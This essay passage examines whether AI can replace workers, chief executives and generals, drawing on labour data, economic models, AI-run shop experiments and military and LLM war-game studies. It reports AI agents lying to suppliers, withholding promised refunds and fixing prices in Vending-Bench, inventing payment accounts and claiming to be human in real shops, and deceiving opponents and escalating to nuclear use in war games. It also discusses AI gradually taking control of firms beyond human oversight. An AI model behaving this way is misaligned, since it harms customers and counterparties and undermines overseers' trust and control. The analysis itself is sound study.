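In *How not to lose your job to AI*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours explains where older assumptions about automation went wrong. Social skills were expected to resist it, yet therapy chatbots have become one of the most popular uses of AI. For creative work, a single "originality" rating hides the difference between brainstorming or writing in many styles, which language models could do well by 2025, and producing new conceptual insights, which remained much harder for them.

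However, a task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes, even when a person still does the rest, so exposure is not the same as automation. AI may make that worker more productive and more valuable.

Forecasts of employment include these effects. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have estimated how employment in various US occupations will change over the coming years. The table shows their forecasts as of mid-2026 next to the older scores for the closest matching occupations.

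| Occupation | Chance of being automatable, Frey and Osborne | Expected change in employment, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.9% | +13.2% |
| Police | 10% | +8.2% |
| Physicians | 0.4% | +7.3% |
| Construction workers | 88% | +6.4% |
| General managers | 16% | +2.3% |
| Janitors and cleaners | 66% | +1.4% |
| Labourers and movers | 85% | +1.3% |
| Software developers | 4–13% | −4.5% |
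| Lawyers | 3.5% | −12.7% |

Nurses and physicians look safe in both columns. Lawyers and software developers looked safe in 2013 but now have the worst prospects in the table. Forecasters expect the number of construction workers to grow. The second column also reflects causes unrelated to AI. For example, an ageing population explains much of the forecast for nurses.

Metaculus has no forecast for chief executives, but one forecaster's comment on general managers suggests why people with authority might keep their jobs longer than their tasks alone would imply. The forecaster thinks much of a manager's work can be automated, but that managers may replace the people under them with AI while keeping their own positions.

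### How often automation eliminates an occupation

The economist James Bessen traced the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, elevator operators. Some others had disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

Elevator operators were unusual because their job consisted almost entirely of one task. Once elevators could stop level with the floor and open their own doors, operators had little left to do except reassure passengers. Even so, automatic elevators existed for decades before most building owners stopped employing operators.

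Most occupations involve several tasks, and automating some of them can even increase employment. Bank tellers are the standard example. As cash machines spread in the United States, the number of tellers in an average branch fell from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for about two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Then online banking took over much of their remaining work, and teller employment has been falling since 2008.

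Bessen's count understates the extent of automation because an occupation remains on the list even if it has lost most of its workers. Farming once employed most people in today's rich countries and now employs a few per cent, but "farmer" is still an occupation. For economic growth, the share of work that machines have taken over matters more than the number of job titles that remain.

### Radiologists

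Radiology looked easy to automate. Radiologists work with digital images, hospitals hold millions of past scans with diagnoses attached, and developers can check a system's answers against those diagnoses. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

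By 2025, US hospitals were struggling to find enough radiologists. In September, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiology was the second-highest-paid medical specialty, with average pay of about $520,000, up 48% from 2015 before allowing for inflation.

AI has nevertheless taken over parts of the work. Hospitals use it to move scans with signs of a stroke or internal bleeding to the front of the queue, to measure tumours and organs, and to draft parts of reports. The clearest evidence of saved labour comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with more than 80,000 women, researchers used AI to decide which images needed only one reader. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers.

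But Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent just over a third of their time reading images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, compare images with the patient's history, discuss findings with other doctors, carry out procedures such as biopsies, and train junior colleagues. Many AI tools look for a single condition, and their accuracy often falls with scanners or patients unlike those in their training data.

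Law and insurance also kept people involved. US regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology by 2025, but nearly all assist a doctor who remains responsible for the diagnosis. Malpractice insurers were reluctant to cover a system working alone. However, a system that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist received European approval in 2022.

Demand for scans kept growing as populations aged and scanning became faster. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His account fits the Swedish trial, but by limiting his claim to image analysis, he concedes that automating a profession's central task is different from automating the profession.

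### Young workers

If language models have reduced employment so far, they have affected early-career workers first. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Tawil reports that, in the November 2025 version of their paper, employment of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% in relative terms since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The researchers found no such fall among older workers or in less exposed occupations.

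Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap at 19%. Because this figure is relative to other workers, part of it could come from hiring in less exposed occupations rather than from lost jobs.

AI is not the only possible cause. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. A tax change that year also made software development more expensive. The Stanford researchers tried to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same firm and by excluding technology companies, and the gap remained. These checks help, but they can't rule out every alternative. For example, a bank that hired too many programmers in 2021 would later have stopped hiring programmers in particular. Tawil notes that other reputable researchers dispute whether AI has affected the labour market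 at all. The Budget Lab at Yale, for instance, found in 2025 that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of computing.

If AI is the cause, beginners may be more affected because their work is easier to specify. A senior lawyer can tell an assistant exactly what to look up, but gets no equally clear instructions on how to keep a client. Automation would then move up each profession and reach the people in charge last, as Kokotajlo's condition requires. It could also make experienced people scarcer, since firms that stop hiring beginners train fewer future managers. One Metaculus forecaster expects this in finance.

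### Why jobs resist

Language models already do well on many individual professional tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. According to Tawil, expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, with a professional's on a subset of 220 tasks and rated it as equal or better 83% of the time.

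A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, thinks such tests miss much of what makes real jobs hard. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he gave leading AI systems three pieces of his own work:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** The result worked, but it contained wrong numbers and lacked some features. He gave AI an even chance of succeeding at the first attempt by late 2027.
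- **Writing an article from survey data.** After two rounds of comments, the draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. He gave even odds by late 2028 or early 2029.
- **Copying a finished article onto two websites.** This is about two hours of dull work. One system could barely copy the text, while another copied it and then invented the footnotes. He gave even odds by mid-2028.

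He ran these tests in February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. His more lasting point is that he would keep his job even if AI could do all three tasks, because he would spend his time on other tasks. For example, if AI wrote better questions for the group's podcast, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People usually notice such tasks only after the more obvious ones have been automated. He concludes that people who say "this job is just doing Y" tend to predict its automation too early.

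Some of the remaining tasks are hard because developers lack the data to train AI on them. 80,000 Hours gives robotics and business strategy as examples. The internet holds a vast amount of text but no comparable record of physical movement, so robots have had less to learn from. There is also no large collection of data on every step founders took to build their companies, and feedback on business strategy is too slow for AI to learn it easily by trial and error. This lack of data bears directly on the danger from AI because it limits what AI can do, not only what people allow it to do.

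Firms can sometimes avoid a difficult task by redesigning the work. Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems, a robotics company, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots did not need to recognise their surroundings. Builders similarly make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions vary less than on a building site. A company might reorganise its management around decisions that AI makes well, instead of waiting for AI that could replace its existing managers.

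Other barriers would remain even if AI could do the whole job. The law may require a person to take responsibility, as it does for some engineers and for lawyers in court. Doctors and lawyers also influence who may practise their professions, and they can lobby to keep AI out. Customers may prefer a person, though 80,000 Hours points out that they often choose a cheaper alternative. Most couples would like live musicians at their wedding, for example, but many settle for a recording. Legal protection may also have limits. One Metaculus forecaster thinks lawyers could be among the first professions to win full protection from AI, but the combined forecast for lawyers still shows the largest fall in the table.

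Rising demand also protects employment, by creating more of the work that people still do even as AI takes over other tasks. This helped bank tellers for two decades and is helping radiologists now. The effect is strongest where people would buy much more of something if it became cheaper, and 80,000 Hours includes research among its examples. Cheaper research could lead companies and governments to fund far more of it and employ more researchers, as long as some of the work still needed people. Chief executives and generals benefit less, because companies and armies don't need more of them when planning becomes cheaper.

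## Can AI do the work of a chief executive?

Chief executives spend most of their working time with other people, which is largely why Frey and Osborne's model scored the job as hard to automate. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School studied 27 heads of large companies, whose assistants logged their time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks. They worked 62.5 hours and attended 37 meetings a week, and the meetings filled about 72% of their working time, according to *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* (Moore, 2018). They mostly met their own senior managers. According to Bloomberg Opinion's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings*, they spent 3% of their meeting time with customers and 1% with suppliers, and they were not a random sample because all 27 had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives.

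A larger study, *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020), found much the same. It tracked how 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries spent a week, through daily phone calls to them or their assistants. On average they spent 70% of their time interacting with others, and much of the rest travelling to meetings or preparing for them. They spent only 4% of their time on emergencies, while Porter and Nohria's executives spent 36% reacting to issues as they arose. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions, since few of the issues that reach a chief executive are emergencies.

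The US government's task list for chief executives covers four kinds of work, each hard for AI in a different way. Parts of the list appear in O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* and Mapping Your Future's *Details for Chief Executives*.

| Kind of work | Examples from the task list | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Evaluating the performance of the company and its staff | People know things that nobody has written down |
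| Allocating money and people | Directing budgets, appointing heads of department | Results may take years to appear |
| Persuasion | Conferring with board members and staff to resolve problems | People have to trust whoever is asking |
| Bearing responsibility | Presiding over or serving on boards | The law requires a person |

The diaries show how long each kind of work takes, but not how much it matters. In a breakdown of Harvard data published by the World Economic Forum (2018), reviews of business units take 25% of chief executives' time and mergers 4%, though one bad merger can do more harm than years of poor reviews. Time spent in meetings also doesn't measure how much of the job is beyond AI, because executives hold many of their meetings to find out what their subordinates know. If AI agents did the subordinates' work, an AI chief executive could read the agents' records directly.

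### Which problems reach the top

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model of why firms have hierarchies. Most problems at work are easy, so it would be wasteful to train everyone to solve the hard ones. Less knowledgeable workers deal with ordinary problems and pass the rest to someone who knows more. In a firm with many layers, the person at the top handles only the problems that no one below could solve.

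Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a two-layer version of this model. Knowledge is the share of problems that a person or an AI agent can solve, and each request for help takes up a fixed part of the manager's time. The number of workers a manager can support is

1 / (time per request × share of problems the workers cannot solve)

If workers can solve 80% of problems, for example, and each request for help takes a tenth of the manager's time, one manager can support 50 workers. If they can solve 90%, the manager can support 100.

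The effect of AI depends on how much it knows. "Basic" AI, which knows about as much as the people who were workers before AI, takes over routine work and pushes some of them into solving problems. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise to large numbers of cheap AI workers. "Advanced" AI, which knows as much as the former managers, answers workers' questions, and the less knowledgeable managers move down into routine work. The most knowledgeable people still gain by having AI do routine work for them. AI can therefore displace middle managers while people still work below and above them.

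The model can also indicate when the top job loses its value. Suppose an executive can solve 95% of problems. If AI agents can solve 80%, the executive can support 50 of them and raise their combined output from 40 units to 47.5, a gain of 7.5. If the agents can solve 90%, the executive can support 100 but adds only 5 units. At 94% the gain is about 1.7, and at 95% it is zero. In this example, the executive keeps most of the advantage until AI is nearly as knowledgeable as the executive, then loses it quickly. Chief executives' pay could therefore give little warning that AI was about to match them.

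Two simplifications limit how well the model applies to chief executives. First, it ranks everyone's knowledge on a single scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption, so people and machines can each solve some problems the other cannot. It is then usually best for one of them to try each problem first and pass on those it can't solve, and neither is simply the other's manager. Second, Ide and Talamàs do not explain where a firm's opportunities come from. Their managers solve the problems that workers bring them, but a chief executive also decides which business the company should be in.

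### Does automation climb the corporate pyramid?

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on the social effects of AI, argues that large office-based firms will automate from the bottom up, in a process it calls "pyramid replacement". It describes six stages:

1. Firms hire fewer entry-level staff.
2. Entry-level hiring stops, and firms hire fewer junior staff.
3. Entry-level jobs disappear, and AI begins to affect management.
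4. AI does almost every job in the company.
5. Only the top executives remain, directing large numbers of AI agents.
6. The boards of a few firms replace the executives too.

According to the essay, firms will cut hiring before they dismiss anyone, because dismissals look bad and early AI systems will still make mistakes. A recession or poor results will then give them a reason for layoffs, and competitors will have to follow. The fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fits the first stage, if AI caused it. The essay describes the last stage as the most speculative, since long-term planning, taste and local knowledge could give human chief executives an advantage for years. It also notes that top executives would themselves make the decision to keep only top executives.

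The opposite view is that automation should pay best at the top of a company. A strategic decision may take only a few pages of text to set out, and in Restrepo's model such work could need little compute. Median pay for the chief executives who now make those decisions was about $17 million at S&P 500 companies in 2024, according to a survey by the research firm Equilar for the Associated Press. At 62.5 hours a week, that is more than $5,000 an hour.

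A large company has little reason to replace its chief executive just to save a salary, because the quality of the decisions matters far more. Bandiera and colleagues scored chief executives on a scale from "managers", who hold one-to-one meetings with production staff and suppliers, to "leaders", who bring together senior people from several departments. A step of one standard deviation towards the leader end was associated with 7% higher sales from the same labour and capital. For the average firm in the sample, with sales of $222 million, that is more than $15 million a year. The figure is a correlation, and they conclude that which type is better depends on the firm. Still, firms that appointed leaders became more productive afterwards, with no sign of improvement beforehand.

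That improvement took three years to appear. A company can give the same hundred invoices to an AI system and a junior employee and compare the results within days, but it cannot repeat the same three years under a different chief executive. So even if AI made better strategic decisions than people, boards would struggle to confirm it. Firms may automate junior jobs first because that work is easier to check, whether or not it is easier for AI to do.

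Chief executives could also lose their jobs without their boards deciding to replace them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to make a group work well together. Competence raises what each worker produces, while coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work.

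Their example includes coders, writers and coordinators. A coordinator is bad at both coding and writing, and would earn 0.7 working alone, less than anyone else. But adding a coordinator to a firm of three coders and three writers raises its output from about 83 to 91, and the coordinator earns 2.4. A test of individual skills would rank coordinators last, which is a reason to doubt that tests of professional tasks measure what executives contribute.

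In the same example, the most productive size for a firm is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of its members. A score of 0.75 gives a firm of six people, 0.95 gives 34 and 0.99 gives 174. At a score of 1 or above, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes. The constant 1.75 is arbitrary, but in the general model too, firms change abruptly once AI agents coordinate well enough. A few very large firms made up mostly of AI could then outcompete firms run by people. In that case executives would lose their jobs at the same time as everyone below them.

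AI agents could in principle coordinate better than people, because copies of one model can share everything they know and pursue the same goal. So far they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite one set of tests in which groups of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or checked results poorly. In another set, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39–70% worse. Imas and colleagues think these coordination problems help explain why large gains in AI's competence have changed the economy so little, and why demand for experienced managers is steady or rising.

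If they are right, organising work is a bottleneck task, and automating it last could delay growth as well as danger. Companies would have plenty of cheap AI workers but too few people able to organise them.

### Simulated companies and real shops

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, by Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment by researchers at the University of Cambridge. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, each ran a simulated car maker. They tried to raise its market value without being dismissed by a simulated board. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner because it had pursued growth and profit so hard in good times that it coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a pandemic. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence of what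 AI can do now, but it does show that a manager can look excellent on ordinary measures until conditions change.

The experiments with real businesses are much smaller. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes one in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers over a messaging system and asked people to restock the shelves.

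The model lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sell online for $15. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Staff talked it into giving discounts, and it resumed them within days of announcing that it would stop. For part of two days it also claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

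By the second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in December 2025, the shop had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss had become rare. The experimenters had switched to the newer models Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added software that showed what each item had cost. They thought one of the most useful changes was making the model follow a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

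They also added a second AI agent as chief executive, to set targets and restrain the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concluded that the chief executive had not helped much and might have made things worse, partly because both agents used the same model and had the same blind spots. Ide and Talamàs's model would predict this, since a manager who knows only what the workers know cannot solve the problems they refer to it. The result also suggests a drawback to building a firm from identical copies, which may coordinate more easily but will tend to miss the same mistakes.

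Neither agent objected to agreeing to sell onions for a fixed price months in advance. An employee had to point out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. During a vote on what to call the chief executive agent, the shopkeeper accepted another employee's claim, made without evidence, that a whole department had backed one name. The shopkeeper then announced that the colleague who had suggested that name had been elected chief executive.

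Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Its second version gives a model $500 to run the business for a simulated year. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time, though it estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Told to do whatever it took to maximise the final balance, the model lied to suppliers, promised refunds that it never paid and, in a version with competitors, agreed with them to fix prices. Such models are therefore not always as generous as the earlier shopkeeper. With different instructions, a newer model could be ruthless, which made more money but would have been illegal in a real business.

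In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, which ran on a Claude model. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised jobs, interviewed and hired staff, chose the stock and found decorators. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend.

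After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. It posted one employee's salary where colleagues could see it. When another employee asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money from a payment account it did not have, much as the office shopkeeper had invented one a year earlier. One employee said Luna forgot things and she had to "boss the boss". In August, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, so it could be strict.

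The losses are weak evidence against AI managers. Four months' rent was $30,000, about half the amount lost, and many new shops lose money under human managers. Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The repeated mistakes are more informative, because they do not depend on the location or the rent. Better tools and procedures largely stopped the office shop from selling below cost, but in the larger shop the AI was still too lenient and still made up facts. Andon Labs said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that it planned to switch to better models as they appeared, so it should eventually be possible to see whether newer models fix these faults.

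Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an AI manager called Mona. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona set the menu, hired a human employee, and applied for food and tax registrations. Mona became active roughly every 30 minutes to deal with whatever had come in. By November the café was still losing money. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

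Even if AI can make executive decisions cheaply, managing a very small business can cost a lot relative to its sales. A café with ten customers still needs a menu, accounts and suppliers, but has very few sales to cover the cost of managing them. For a company with a billion dollars in sales, the same cost would be negligible. AI management may therefore make financial sense in large companies first, although so far people have tested it in tiny ones, where mistakes cost less.

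### Holding the post and making the decisions

Even an AI that made excellent decisions could not legally join a company's board. Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which applies to most large US companies, requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human. Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, but allows other companies to fill the remaining seats.

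These rules cover directors, and a chief executive doesn't have to be a director. But AI has no legal personality in either country, so it cannot hold an office, sign a contract in its own name or go to prison. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive of a listed company to certify its financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. The San Francisco shop works within similar limits. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, and its human team handles personnel matters such as paying people whose shifts Luna cancels, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

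None of this stops a company from letting AI make its decisions and paying a person to approve them, though the law sets some limits. Under sections 173 and 174 of the Companies Act, UK directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, so a director who signed everything unread would be breaking the law. But directors routinely rely on expert advice, and it would be hard to prove that one who read a two-page summary and agreed with it had failed to exercise judgement. If the AI built up a better record than its human supervisors, rejecting its advice might become harder to defend in court than following it.

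Companies would have a strong reason to let their chief executives approve almost everything AI recommends. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is lower when AI can only give advice than when it can also work independently. A firm that does this gets most of the benefit of independent AI while AI officially remains an adviser.

Whether such a chief executive's work counts as automated depends on how much the person's review improves the AI's decisions. If the person often changes them, usually for the better, part of the work is still human. That was the case in Anthropic's shop, where people had to approve purchases and stopped the onion contract. If the person almost never changes the decisions, or changes them at random, AI is doing the work.

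If a human chief executive only approved decisions, the salary would hardly affect growth, but the delay could if AI made decisions much faster than people do. Someone who worked 62.5 hours a week and spent five minutes on each decision could approve 750 a week, which might be far too few for a company run by thousands of AI agents. But chief executives already avoid this problem with human subordinates by approving budgets and general policies and leaving individual decisions to others. They could do the same with AI, so the legal requirement for a human chief executive would probably not hold back growth for long.

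The same arrangement offers less protection against the danger from AI than it appears to. Control over a company's money and staff gives real power, and AI can gain that control without anyone changing jobs. A board can switch off an AI system more easily than it can dismiss a powerful chief executive, but only while someone else can run the company. A firm that had gone through the first five stages of pyramid replacement would have no junior or middle managers left to take over. Its executives would keep the legal right to overrule the AI long after doing so would cause too much harm to the company. If this happened in many companies at once, people could lose influence gradually, in the way Kokotajlo describes, without any single event at which they lost it.

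To tell whether AI is taking over the work of chief executives, researchers could look at how much money AI systems may spend without approval, how often executives reject their recommendations, and whether companies could still operate if they had to turn the systems off. These measures would be better evidence than employment figures, which would not reveal the change because every company would still have a chief executive.

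## Can AI do the work of a general?

Generals get even less feedback than chief executives, since an officer can spend a career preparing for a war that never comes. But much of the work that supports a general's decisions is analysis and planning, and armed forces have begun to use software for some of it.

Command involves roughly five tasks: assessing the situation, generating and comparing plans, allocating forces, giving orders, and taking responsibility for the result. Armed forces already use AI to help assess the situation. The US military's Project Maven, for example, searches drone images and video for possible targets. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that developers are building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine information from many sources and help manage a battle.

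Planning is also partly automated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several US programmes that use language models to propose "courses of action", the military term for possible plans. The most ambitious is Thunderforge, which began in March 2025 and involves Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific have piloted it for war games and for planning across a theatre of war, which is work for generals and their staffs.

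Software can also turn a plan into detailed instructions. *IFPV* (2026) describes an experimental system in which four kinds of AI agent convert a commander's broad intention into a sequence of actions for several aircraft, ships or vehicles. The system then tests the plan in a simulation, because language models still invent facts and reason poorly about the consequences of actions. But giving an order also requires authority. US Air Force battle managers, for example, prepare information for space and cyber operations that they have no authority to carry out (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). AI could likewise do all of that preparation without having the authority to give the order.

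Militaries have used some of these tools in combat. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that the head of US Air Force special operations credited one with saving many aircraft during a 2026 operation. This is a commander's impression, and measured comparisons between such tools and people come mainly from experiments.

### Software against human planners

The best-known experiments are the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) series. Six companies and one Air Force team built software for each of the two rounds in the table.

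| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Matching aircraft and weapons to targets | Planning operations, from airstrikes to protecting a drifting ship |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time, people | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality, software | About as accurate as people | 97% of plans workable (best tool) |
| Quality, people | No figure | 48% of plans workable |

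In DASH 2, teams of people competed against teams that also had software. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the US Department of War (the Defense Department). That is about 300 per problem, far more than any commander could read, so the extra options help only if the software can also pick out the good ones. A Space Force general said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some of the plans were not viable, giving the example of a heat-seeking weapon chosen for a cloudy day.

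DASH 3 produced the more striking result. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, and DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the figures in the table. The Air Force judged the plans itself and had an interest in the tools doing well. It also compared the best tool with people in general, which makes the software look better.

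The conditions suited the software too. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes the colonel in charge as saying that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could use it. Human operators added the effects of bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them.

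The colonel said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, cutting the time for one by 95% would shorten the whole process by only about 7%.

The Air Force has since tried to combine the tools. The colonel told DefenseScoop that early results from a 2026 experiment called MASH again showed much faster decisions, though the Air Force was still analysing the experiment. In July 2026 another round put a member of the Space Force in charge of a mixed crew and measured the operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. That round still took place in an unclassified setting, away from the networks commanders use in war.

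The people in these experiments were battle managers, who solve problems that last minutes or hours. The experiments did not test whether the software could judge if a campaign was worth fighting or when to end it. The results are good evidence that AI can take over some staff work, but they provide little evidence about whether it can do the work of a general.

### China's "virtual commander"

Chinese researchers have reportedly tried to automate the top of the military hierarchy. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, *South China Morning Post*, June 2024) describes a system at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. The system held supreme command in simulated wars involving every branch of the armed forces. Its designers modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. They confined it to the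 laboratory because China forbids AI from leading its forces.

The report is based on a single paper in which researchers describe their own system. The Chinese journal that published it also seems to have published the paper behind another disputed story in the same newspaper. In January 2024 the newspaper reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares of Baidu, which makes one of them, fell 11.5% on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper behind that story showed no link between Baidu and the military.

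The virtual commander probably exists, since a public paper describes it, but that doesn't show it would be a good general. A simulation can test a commander only against the kind of war its designers imagined. Defense One (2025) is similarly uncertain about how useful "War Skull", a Chinese war-gaming system that adapts its strategy to different opponents, would be in real combat, partly because such systems can behave unpredictably in complex situations.

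### War games played by language models

Researchers outside the military have studied how language models handle international crises. An early paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, the most advanced being GPT-4. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight countries, choosing among 27 actions for each country on each of 14 days. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and for no clear reason, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

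The four models with safety training rarely or never used nuclear weapons. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. It once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

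At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times, twice because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. The game offered eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model used any. When a player took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

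The game's rules explain much of this. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A model playing only to win therefore had good reason to escalate and none to concede. Some scenarios also described an opportunity that might never return, or set a deadline after which the side that was behind would lose.

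*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed the reward for winning. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis, and varied which real country each model was advising. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers on escalation. With threats included, the figure ranged from 8% to 23% across models.

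Even a 1.9% chance of nuclear use per decision would be a serious risk in a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried that risk independently, about 45% of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. That is still well below the 95% that Payne found, so his rules and scenarios probably account for much of the difference.

For anyone considering AI commanders, it matters more that the models' behaviour depended heavily on circumstances. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it turned aggressive and won six out of eight. An army that had tested it only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaves with one. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the researchers asked each question five times with the answer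 options in a different order. A model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts on escalation.

Payne's models also deceived each other without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60–70% of its more aggressive moves. An AI adviser that behaved this way could mislead its own side as well as the enemy, although the game did not test this.

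None of these games closely resembles a general's work. The models acted as or advised national leaders, who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Generals advise those leaders and carry out their orders. A model that picks an action from a list does not have to supply an army, judge whether a subordinate's report is true, or persuade exhausted troops to keep fighting. Payne's study also had no human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite a different study, of a war game between the United States and China without nuclear weapons, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

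### Why people may keep command

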